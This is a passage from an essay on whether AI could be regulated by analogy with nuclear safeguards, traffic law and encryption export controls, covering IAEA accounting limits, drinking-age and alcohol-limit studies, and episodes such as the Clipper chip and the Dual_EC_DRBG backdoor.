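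Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. A significant quantity, 8 kilograms, is about 0.1 per cent of that. Measurements at such plants were typically accurate to about 1 per cent, or 75 kilograms, which is more than nine significant quantities. If the accounts were 8 kilograms short, nobody could tell whether someone had taken the plutonium or the measurements were slightly wrong.

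The smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect was larger still. The IAEA used the formula *E* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*, where *σ* is the measurement error as a fraction and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two full counts. The factor 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645. Inspectors set the alarm at 1.645 times the typical error to keep false alarms to 5 per cent, and a real loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 times the error to be caught 95 per cent of the time. With one count a year, the result is 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,500, or roughly the 246 kilograms that Miller calculated, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

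More frequent counts would lower the threshold because less plutonium passes through between them. By the same formula, monthly counts would lower it to about 20 kilograms. But that is still more than two significant quantities, and operators have to clear material out of the equipment for each full count.

Real plants have had gaps of this size. In January 2003 Japan announced that since 1977 its reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected. In April the government cut the figure to 59 kilograms, blamed a computational error and ruled out any theft, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, since most of the correction was plutonium in waste that is hard to measure. At a nearby fuel factory, about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994, apparently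 because powder was stuck in the equipment. The operator eventually spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install replacements.

None of these gaps turned out to be a diversion. But they show that even an inspector with perfect access to a large plant can't rely on the accounts alone, and also needs seals, cameras and knowledge of how the plant runs.

A secret plant has no accounts for inspectors to check. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that requires fuller declarations and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. In countries that have accepted it, the IAEA tries to reach a "broader conclusion" that no undeclared material exists. It had reached this conclusion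 for 65 countries in 2014. The number had risen to 75 in its report for 2025, with evaluation still under way in another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

### Kemp's case against relying on scarcity

These measures may rely on a chokepoint that could keep a country from building a bomb in 1950 but no longer can. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, bases this argument on the history of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. Engineers developed the basic version in the 1960s, and Kemp concludes that nearly every country could now build it without foreign help or any material that export controls can cover.

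The evidence comes from centrifuge development in twenty countries and from once-secret studies by the American and British governments. Kemp's team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Centrifuge technology had not advanced, and ordinary industry had caught up with it. Kemp told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research programme competently, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this.

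A centrifuge plant can be far smaller than Oak Ridge and use far less power. According to Kemp, one able to supply a bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. It would be very hard to find. If a country can build such a plant by itself, suppliers have nothing to withhold, and inspectors may not know where to look.

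On this view, the small number of nuclear-armed countries is poor evidence that supply controls work. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most capable countries hold back because they face no threat that would justify a bomb, because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of weapons, and because they see restraint as part of responsible behaviour. Governments that want to prevent new nuclear powers should therefore reduce the threats that make countries want weapons and strengthen the norm against having them. Peter Jenkins, in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes this as a rebalancing away from over-dependence on supply controls, in a dispute that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

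Two years after Kemp, Acton estimated that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars. This is higher than Kemp's price, but it includes the cost of developing the technology, whereas Kemp's is for a small finished plant. Many governments could afford even the higher figure, so the main argument still holds.

### What controls can still do

The best reply is that controls can still help by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and harder to hide, even if they don't make one impossible. Montgomery defends this view in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* using what looks like the worst failure of controls, the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

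The stolen plans were incomplete and described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge. According to Kemp, Pakistan took six years to complete its design, whereas countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took two years on average. Khan's customers inherited the difficult design, and because they all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agents had penetrated the network by 2000, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment to Libya from the factory to the ship. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges through the network slowed the spread of weapons.

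This is good evidence about countries that try to buy enrichment technology abroad, but weaker evidence about a country that builds a simple centrifuge with its own engineers. By Kemp's figures, that route would take less time and leave fewer foreign orders to trace. Controls may therefore catch impatient and badly organised governments but miss competent ones. That would still be useful, because governments that seek outside help are often the ones least able to manage without it.

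Inspectors have also exposed programmes in time for others to act. Acton notes that the IAEA's board found North Korea in noncompliance in 1994 and Iran in 2005, before either had a nuclear weapon. North Korea tested one in 2006, after other countries failed to agree on an effective response to the warning.

Both sides can cite the countries that could build a bomb but haven't. Harris counted 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and at least six of them have no nuclear weapons, since only nine countries do. Japan alone holds about 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. That is more than 1,200 significant quantities, so a shortage of material can't explain why Japan has no bomb. Montgomery accepts that a lack of motive helped to stop early programmes in Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and several other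 countries.

Since centrifuges became easy to make, the gap between the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons and the number that have them has grown. If scarcity of material had been the main thing holding countries back, more of them should have built weapons. This favours Kemp's account of motives over the chokepoint. The test is a rough one, because the Cold War ended over the same period and inspectors gained new powers after the discovery in Iraq.

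Inspections can also affect a country's motives. A country may refrain from building a bomb partly because inspectors assure it that its neighbour isn't building one. West Germany hoped to give Moscow this reassurance. Safeguards can therefore support restraint even in a country that could easily make its own material.

### Iran and the limits of access

Iran is an example of inspectors losing sight of nuclear material. The IAEA estimated that before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). That would contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities.

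On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November the IAEA (2025) was still asking for access to the damaged sites and the enriched uranium.

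A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again. An interim peace accord followed in June. Grossi said it gave inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them. By November, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, and that Iran hadn't said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA didn't know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors aim to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but they had been without access for 17 months.

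The IAEA and Iran disagree about who is to blame for the disruption to inspections. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that the attacks, not Iran, had caused the disruption, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Whoever is right, the IAEA cannot force its way in. Other governments may also hesitate to declare a new plant if they think the declaration could help someone bomb it.

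Safeguards are working better elsewhere. The IAEA could not check some of Ukraine's declared material because of the war, but it found no sign of diversion there. In September 2026 Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that Syria's new government had helped the IAEA resolve questions about a suspected secret reactor, which Israel had destroyed in 2007. Syria had refused to answer them for years. The breakthrough came from the change of government, while the inspectors' powers stayed much the same.

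### How nuclear technology does on the four conditions

Nuclear technology meets condition (a), that someone other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use. Treaty members and the IAEA's board decide what a country must declare and which inspectors it must admit.

Condition (b), that the rules don't require a redesign, holds in most cases. Inspectors can safeguard an ordinary power reactor without requiring a new design that can't produce plutonium. But under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to redesign and rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would produce less weapons-grade plutonium. The negotiators evidently didn't trust inspection alone at the most sensitive plants, even with the deal's enhanced monitoring.

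Legitimate use has survived, as condition (d) requires. Acton counts 71 countries, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, and companies from seven countries sell power reactors abroad. The burden falls mainly on countries that want enrichment or reprocessing, because the few suppliers of these technologies rarely sell them. Many developing countries resent this, especially while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. But a country that buys its fuel can usually run a nuclear power station without either technology.

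Condition (c) is that misuse has fallen or stayed low. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later there are nine. His forecast isn't a reliable guide to what would have happened without controls, and some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb very much. Misuse has clearly stayed low, but the chokepoint probably contributed more to this in the decades before the centrifuge than it has since. A government that can make its own material with centrifuges in a building the size of a cafeteria has to be persuaded not to, and inspections help mainly by showing it that its rivals are holding back too.

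## Cars, drivers and traffic law

There are too many cars for any government to track them the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. The United States alone had about 215 million motor vehicles by the end of the twentieth century, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. Governments regulate drivers instead, because there is no chokepoint to control.

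### Licences, number plates and insurance

They do this mainly with four tools:

- **Licensing.** People have to pass a test before they may drive alone, and a court or licensing office can take the licence away.
- **Registration.** A number plate links each car to a person whom the police can find.
- **Compulsory insurance.** Insurance pays the victims of a crash, and insurers charge more to drivers with a bad record.
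- **Policing.** Most driving happens on public roads, where other people can see a car swerve or run a red light.

Number plates, licences and insurance work best together. When a camera photographs a speeding car, the police use the plate to find the registered keeper, who pays a fine or names the driver. After several offences the driver may lose their licence, and the insurer will probably raise their premium well before that. The only change this requires to the car is a plate on each end. But a banned driver can still start a car, so the system only deters people who think they might get caught.

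In the United States, the federal government regulates cars and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet them, as NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* explains. The states issue licences, register cars and decide what counts as drunk driving. Congress has used highway funding to influence state laws. In 1984 it threatened to withhold funds from states with a drinking age below 21, and all 50 had complied by 1988. It later used highway funding to push for a lower alcohol limit for drivers, according to *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities*.

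### The drinking age

States changed their laws at different times, so researchers can compare states. The drinking age is especially useful because states both lowered and raised it. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996) reports that 29 states lowered it between 1970 and 1975, and that teenage crashes then increased. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* cites a review of more than 49 studies that found alcohol-related crashes rose 10 per cent when states lowered the age and fell 16 per cent among people under 21 when states raised it. A general trend towards safer roads could explain the fall but not the earlier rise.

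Comparing crashes at night with those during the day provides another check, since people do most of their drinking at night. *Raising the alcohol purchase age* (1987) examined drivers aged 16 to 24 involved in fatal crashes in 48 states over ten years. In the 26 states that raised the age, the change cut young drivers' involvement in fatal crashes at night by 13 per cent and had a much smaller effect during the day.

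Some economists think these estimates are too high. Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, used 30 years of state data and found that the apparent national effect came from states that raised the age before Congress pressured them, and that even in those states it didn't last much beyond the first year. States that acted voluntarily may also have been getting tougher on drunk driving in other ways. Grant (2011), in *Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, adds that the estimated effects shrank in later studies, though a group that favours a lower drinking age funded his work.

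In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) compared Americans just under 21 with those just over it, rather than comparing states. The groups are nearly identical except that only the older one can buy alcohol legally. At 21, the number of days on which people drink jumps by 21 per cent and the death rate by 9 per cent, partly because of car crashes. The drinking age therefore seems to protect people while it applies to them. It may save fewer lives overall than these figures suggest, because some people may be in most danger when they first start drinking freely, at whatever age that is.

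### Alcohol limits and enforcement

Most countries also set a limit on a driver's blood-alcohol concentration. A limit of 0.08 means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, a 1996 review, describes a comparison of five states that lowered their limit to 0.08 with five neighbours that didn't. Fatal crashes involving drunk drivers fell 16 per cent in the states that lowered their limit, relative to the neighbours. Other estimates of the effect are as low as 5 per cent.

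The effect of the limit is hard to separate from that of other measures. When California adopted the 0.08 limit in 1990, it also let police take a drunk driver's licence on the spot. *Preventing Impaired Driving*, a 1999 review, cites a study that attributed most of the improvement to the licence rule. That would still be a success for rules on drivers, but it suggests that quick punishment matters more than the exact limit.

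Utah went further and lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018. NHTSA's *Utah's .05% Law Shows Promise to Save Lives, Improve Road Safety* reports that the state's fatal crash rate fell 19.8 per cent in 2019, with few extra arrests and no economic losses. *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026), the publisher's summary of a study by Li, Fell and colleagues, reports that deaths involving alcohol fell more in Utah than in its six neighbouring states, while other road deaths showed no such change.

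However, the main comparison was between only two years, 2016 and 2019, and 2019 turned out to be unusually good. Utah counted 27 alcohol-related deaths that year, 67 in 2022 and 47 in 2023, according to the *Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024). Drunk-driving deaths also rose across the country in those years, so the increase doesn't prove the law failed, but the first-year figures probably overstate its lasting effect. KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country* reports that only 6 per cent of drunk-driving arrests in 2024 involved a level in the newly banned range, between 0.05 and 0.079, and that the average was 0.15.

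Scotland made the same change in December 2014, while England and Wales kept the 0.08 limit. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2019) compared weekly accident rates from 2013 to 2016, using automatic traffic counters to adjust for changes in the amount of driving. Scotland's accident rate didn't fall, and it rose 7 per cent relative to England and Wales. Serious and fatal accidents showed a similar pattern. The only change in the expected direction was a 0.7 per cent drop in alcohol sales in bars and restaurants.

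The researchers suggest weak enforcement as the explanation, because Scotland introduced neither extra policing nor random breath tests. They cite a study of 15 European countries that linked a limit of 0.05 or lower to 7.4 per cent fewer deaths per distance driven. After allowing for random breath testing, that estimate dropped to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The Australian state of Queensland, however, had 18 per cent fewer fatal accidents after lowering its limit in 1982, before random tests began. Newswise reported that Fell and Scherer pooled 37 international studies and found that lower limits reduced fatal alcohol-related crashes by 9.2 per cent on average, though Scotland fell short of that average.

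### Speed cameras and seat-belt campaigns

Speed cameras make speeding drivers much more likely to be caught. In a 2010 Cochrane review, Wilson and colleagues found 28 studies that had counted crashes near cameras, and all of them reported a fall. The reductions ranged from 8 to 49 per cent for all crashes, and 11 to 44 per cent for those that killed or seriously injured someone. Some of this may be luck, because authorities often put cameras where crashes have recently clustered, and crashes there would probably have fallen the next year anyway. But luck is unlikely to explain all 28 results.

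The effects of temporary enforcement can fade. Pressley, Puri and He (2023), in *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York*, studied an annual campaign in which police look for people not wearing seat belts. The share of vehicle occupants who died in the crashes they examined was 40.9 per cent before the campaign, 32.9 per cent during it or just afterwards, and 37.1 per cent later.

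Results from poorer countries are mixed. *Evidence From the Decade of Action for Road Safety* describes a programme in two Mexican areas that combined drunk-driving enforcement with campaigns for seat belts and child seats. Crashes fell in both areas, but deaths did not clearly fall in either.

### Safer drivers, cars and roads

American traffic deaths fell from 150 per billion kilometres driven in 1921 to 9.4 in 2002. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died that year. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released in November, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles (about 6.3 per billion kilometres). The country still has one of the highest road death rates in the rich world, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts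 crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

Traffic law was not the only cause of this decline. According to a history by the CDC, the US public health agency, engineers also improved the roads with better lighting, guardrails, barriers between opposing lanes and poles that break away when hit.

Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimates the contribution of safer vehicles by working backwards from records of fatal crashes. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags, and air bags prevent about a quarter of such deaths, then about 510 would have died without them. Repeating this for each technology gives the number of people who would have died if cars had stayed as they were in 1960 and nobody had worn a belt. For 2012, that number is 49,214 people in cars and light trucks, compared with the 21,696 who actually died.

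Between 1960 and 2012, the distance Americans drove each year rose from about 719 billion to 2,969 billion miles, while deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per 100 million miles. With 1960 cars and no seat belts, the 2012 rate would have been about 1.7. Better roads and medical care, changes in driving and other factors therefore more than halved the death rate, and safer vehicles and seat belts more than halved it again.

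The second half of that improvement also depended partly on rules for drivers. Seat belts, which work only when worn, account for more than half of the lives that Kahane credits to vehicle technology. Between 1984 and 1988, as states passed laws requiring people to wear them, the number of lives saved by vehicle technology each year rose from about 4,800 to 11,300. Kahane also points out that without safer cars, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of the same deaths.

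Drunk driving offers better evidence of a change in behaviour. Between 1982 and 1995, deaths in crashes involving alcohol fell from 25,165 to 17,274, while other road deaths rose from 18,780 to 24,524. Safer cars and roads should have reduced both. Less drunk driving saved an estimated 153,000 lives between 1982 and 2001, more than the 129,000 saved by greater use of seat belts. Laws weren't the only cause, since campaigners were also persuading people that drunk driving was shameful.

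### Traffic law on the four conditions

Traffic law meets condition (a), since legislators, courts and police, rather than car designers, set and enforce the rules on driving. It also meets condition (d), since the rules haven't stopped Americans from driving. They drive about four times as many miles as they did in 1960.

Condition (b), that the rules take effect without a redesign, held for most of the past century but holds less well now. Courts can make a convicted drunk driver install a breath tester that stops the car from starting, which changes only the offender's car. But in 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology that prevents drunk driving in all new cars, and the agency missed its 2024 deadline. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns drivers when they speed. These mandates suggest that lawmakers don't think rules on drivers are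 enough.

Automation also makes it harder to separate regulating drivers from regulating cars. In March 2026 US crash investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, contributed to two fatal crashes, and Axios reports that they called for better systems to monitor drivers. When a car does some of the driving, its engineers have to help make sure the driver is paying attention.

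Traffic law has reduced the misuse of cars but has not come close to ending it, so whether it meets condition (c) depends on how much misuse a society will accept. Drunk driving fell sharply in the 1980s and early 1990s, and studies suggest that several laws contributed. But crashes involving drunk drivers still killed 12,429 Americans in 2023, 25 per cent more than a decade earlier.

### Getaway cars and vehicle attacks

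Cars' narrow range of uses may explain much of this success. A few kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and drunk driving, cause much of the harm, and a legislator can describe each in a sentence.

Traffic law is much less useful against harms that aren't driving offences. Doctorow's bank robber may drive away at the speed limit, with a valid licence and insurance. His number plate may help the police find him, unless he has stolen the car or changed the plates.

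On 1 January 2025 a man drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people before police shot him dead. He had steered onto the pavement to get around a police car blocking the road. The city was replacing the street's old bollards at the time. Renting a truck and driving it into town are ordinary and legal, so traffic police had nothing to notice until the last few seconds. New Orleans responded with more police and stronger barriers, as other cities had done after similar attacks, but while barriers can protect places such as a famous street or a Christmas market, they can't protect every pavement.

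Vehicle design has occasionally limited the harm from deliberate attacks. When an attacker drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the lorry's automatic brakes stopped it after about 70 or 80 metres, according to German media. The manufacturer had fitted the brakes to prevent accidental collisions, and they probably saved lives. But a driver can usually override these brakes by pressing the accelerator, so they are an unreliable defence against someone who intends to cause harm.

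### Visibility, traceability and limited harm

Low generality may not fully explain why the law can govern how people drive, because drivers are also easy to see and trace. They use public roads, in large vehicles with number plates. If cars were invisible and had no plates, speed limits would be almost impossible to enforce, even though they would be just as easy to write.

The evidence on enforcement supports this explanation. Drivers in Scotland and Queensland used cars for the same purposes, and both places banned driving above the same alcohol limit, so the range of uses can't explain why one law seems to have worked and the other didn't. The chance of getting caught might explain it, although attitudes to drinking and general road safety also differed. A camera can easily detect speeding, but a police officer usually has to stop a driver to find out whether he is drunk.

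Visibility would do little good if misuse looked the same as legitimate use. Thousands of people could have watched the New Orleans attacker drive through the city without seeing anything wrong. Observers can recognise driving offences because cars have a narrow range of uses, and number plates help the police trace the driver. Cars have both advantages, so we can't tell from them whether either would be enough alone. Anyone who wants to regulate AI by its use, as governments do with cars, therefore has to ask who would see the misuse and how they would trace the user.

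Traffic law can also wait until people misbehave before restricting them. About two-thirds of the people arrested for drunk driving had never been arrested for it before, according to *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, so taking licences away from known offenders would not have affected most of them. A society can tolerate this because each drunk driver does limited harm, and fear of losing a licence or going to prison deters many others. The New Orleans attacker killed far more people than a typical drunk driver does, and the threat of punishment didn't stop him.

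## Encryption software and the attempts to control its use

Nobody can tell from an encrypted message whether it contains a hospital record or a ransom demand, whereas traffic police can see a car swerve. Encryption also has no chokepoint, because anyone can copy the software. Governments have still tried to control its use since the 1970s, mostly by getting companies to change the software.

The *key* that scrambles and unscrambles a message is a secret number. If the scrambling method has no flaws, an eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can do no better than try every possible key. A 1-bit key is either 0 or 1, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible values, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values.

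### Export limits and 40-bit keys

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments used encryption. Then businesses began to send sensitive data between computers, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a key over an open line. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. As Vermeer recounts, the agency failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. The agency then warned an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules, and the press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists. In 1979 the NSA began discussing the problem openly with academics, who eventually accepted a limited review of their research on national security grounds.

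US law classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but a company needed a licence to sell strong encryption products abroad. From 1992 the government quickly approved some products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered one version with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

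In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could try about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

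The US government's standard for unclassified data used a 56-bit key, and the machine found one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. A 56-bit key is 65,536 times as hard to find as a 40-bit key because it has 16 more bits. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than a 56-bit key, so no machine can find it by guessing.

The 40-bit limit made sense only while the NSA had far more computing power than anyone else. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. By then the limit was exposing foreign customers' data to thieves as well as to the NSA.

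### PGP and the Bernstein case

Export limits work best on companies, which have something to lose. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys much longer than 40 bits. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

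The export rules didn't cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the same code. PGP's supporters used this distinction in 1997, when they printed the source code (the text that programmers write) of a new version and shipped the books to Europe. Volunteers there scanned more than 6,000 pages and turned them back into a working program.

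Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that a government requirement to get a licence before speaking is censorship. A federal judge agreed in 1996, as did two of the three judges on an appeals court in 1999.

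The victory was narrower than people often suggest. The appeals judges' ruling covered source code, which people can read, but not finished software. Their court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended in 2003 without a binding decision. But another appeals court held in 2000 that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, and lawyers now argue about whether that protection extends to AI model weights.

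### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called *key escrow*, in which people could have strong encryption if the government could get a spare key. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls this way.

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it so that neither could use it alone. When two people began a call, their phones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that conversation. The chip sent a copy of the new key along with the call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could record the call, ask the agencies for the two halves of the permanent key, decrypt the copy and listen.

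The scheme would fail if callers could leave out the copy of the key, so a chip refused to decrypt a call unless a 16-bit check number matched. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, realised that because there were only 65,536 possible check numbers, a caller could feed random data to a chip until it accepted some by luck. He estimated that this would take about 42 minutes. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police would have no usable copy of the key.

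A longer check number would have made this much harder, but the designers had no similar fix for the lack of customers. Using Clipper was voluntary, and a foreign company had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. The government bought most of the Clipper phones that AT&T sold. The administration then tried to promote spare keys through export rules. From the end of 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys, and it dropped that condition two years later.

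### Why the limits ended, and whether they had worked

By the late 1990s banks, hospitals and online shops all needed encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. A 1996 report by the National Research Council had concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Some controls remain, such as those on sales to countries under US embargo.

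Foreign competition was a strong argument against the limits because it suggested that they weren't keeping encryption from anyone. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, when American and British officials were again considering compulsory access for police. They asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for examples, then searched app stores, Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source, meaning anyone could read and copy the code.

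A ban in one country does little to remove such a product. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under new names. Schneier and colleagues conclude that compulsory access would mostly affect innocent people, because clever criminals could easily switch to foreign products. They grant that it would catch criminals too lazy or ignorant to switch, but expect the police to catch those people without it.

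The survey shows that alternatives exist, but not how many people use them or how good they are. Schneier and colleagues judged quality mainly from the products' own marketing. They also found fewer foreign products than were counted in 1999, although far more people were using encryption by 2016. A count of products is therefore a poor measure of use. Most people rely on whatever comes with their phone or browser.

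This helps to explain a disagreement about the export limits. Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that the limits did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption, while Vermeer thinks they very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption, although motivated users still got it. Both can be right, because someone who looked for strong encryption in 1995 could find PGP, but someone in Paris who installed Netscape got 40-bit keys and probably never noticed. That was useful to the NSA for some years, since many of its targets would not have looked for stronger encryption, though the ones it most wanted to monitor were also the most likely to do so.

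### Flaws that outlasted the limits

Companies added weak ciphers, known as "export-grade" encryption, to their software to satisfy the export rules, and the ciphers stayed there after the rules ended. A browser and a website select a cipher at the start of each secure connection, and many websites still accepted the weak ones in case an old browser needed them.

In 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wifi, could alter a browser's opening message so that it appeared to ask for export-grade encryption. The website would reply with a weak 512-bit public key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. (Public keys of this type are longer than the keys described above because an attacker can find the secret by factoring a large number, which is much faster than guessing.) Breaking the key took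 several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. About a quarter of the web servers that offered encryption were vulnerable, 15 years after the rules stopped requiring anyone to support weak keys.

Emergency services had a similar problem. In 2023 researchers published flaws in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and other public safety organisations use in many countries. One of its ciphers, designed with export controls in mind, took an 80-bit key but included a secret step that reduced it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary laptop can try in about a minute.

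### When safety and resistance to control are the same property

Chokepoints and generality only partly explain why these controls did so much damage. The controls also made encryption itself less safe, whereas an inspector's seal doesn't make a reactor more likely to melt down and a number plate doesn't weaken a car's brakes. Encryption protects a bank's customers by making their data unreadable to anyone without the key, which usually includes police running a wiretap. If engineers build in a way around the encryption for the police, they make the product less safe for everyone who uses it.

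The clearest example is a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA largely designed Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, approved it.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together, and adding *Q* to itself *r* times gives a new point, *rQ*. A computer can do this easily, but working out *r* from *Q* and *rQ* is practically impossible. At each step, the generator takes a secret number *r*, gives out most of the digits of *rQ* as its random output, and uses *rP* to produce its next secret number.

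Normally nobody can get from *rQ* to *rP*. But suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can multiply the output by *d*:

*d* × *rQ* = *r* × *dQ* = *rP*

They can now calculate the generator's next secret number and predict everything it produces from then on. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so they have to try up to 65,536 versions of *rQ*, but a computer can do that quickly.

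Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST told people to stop using it and withdrew it the following year. Nobody has published the NSA's value of *d*, but few cryptographers doubt that the agency had one. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, states that the NSA backdoored the generator.

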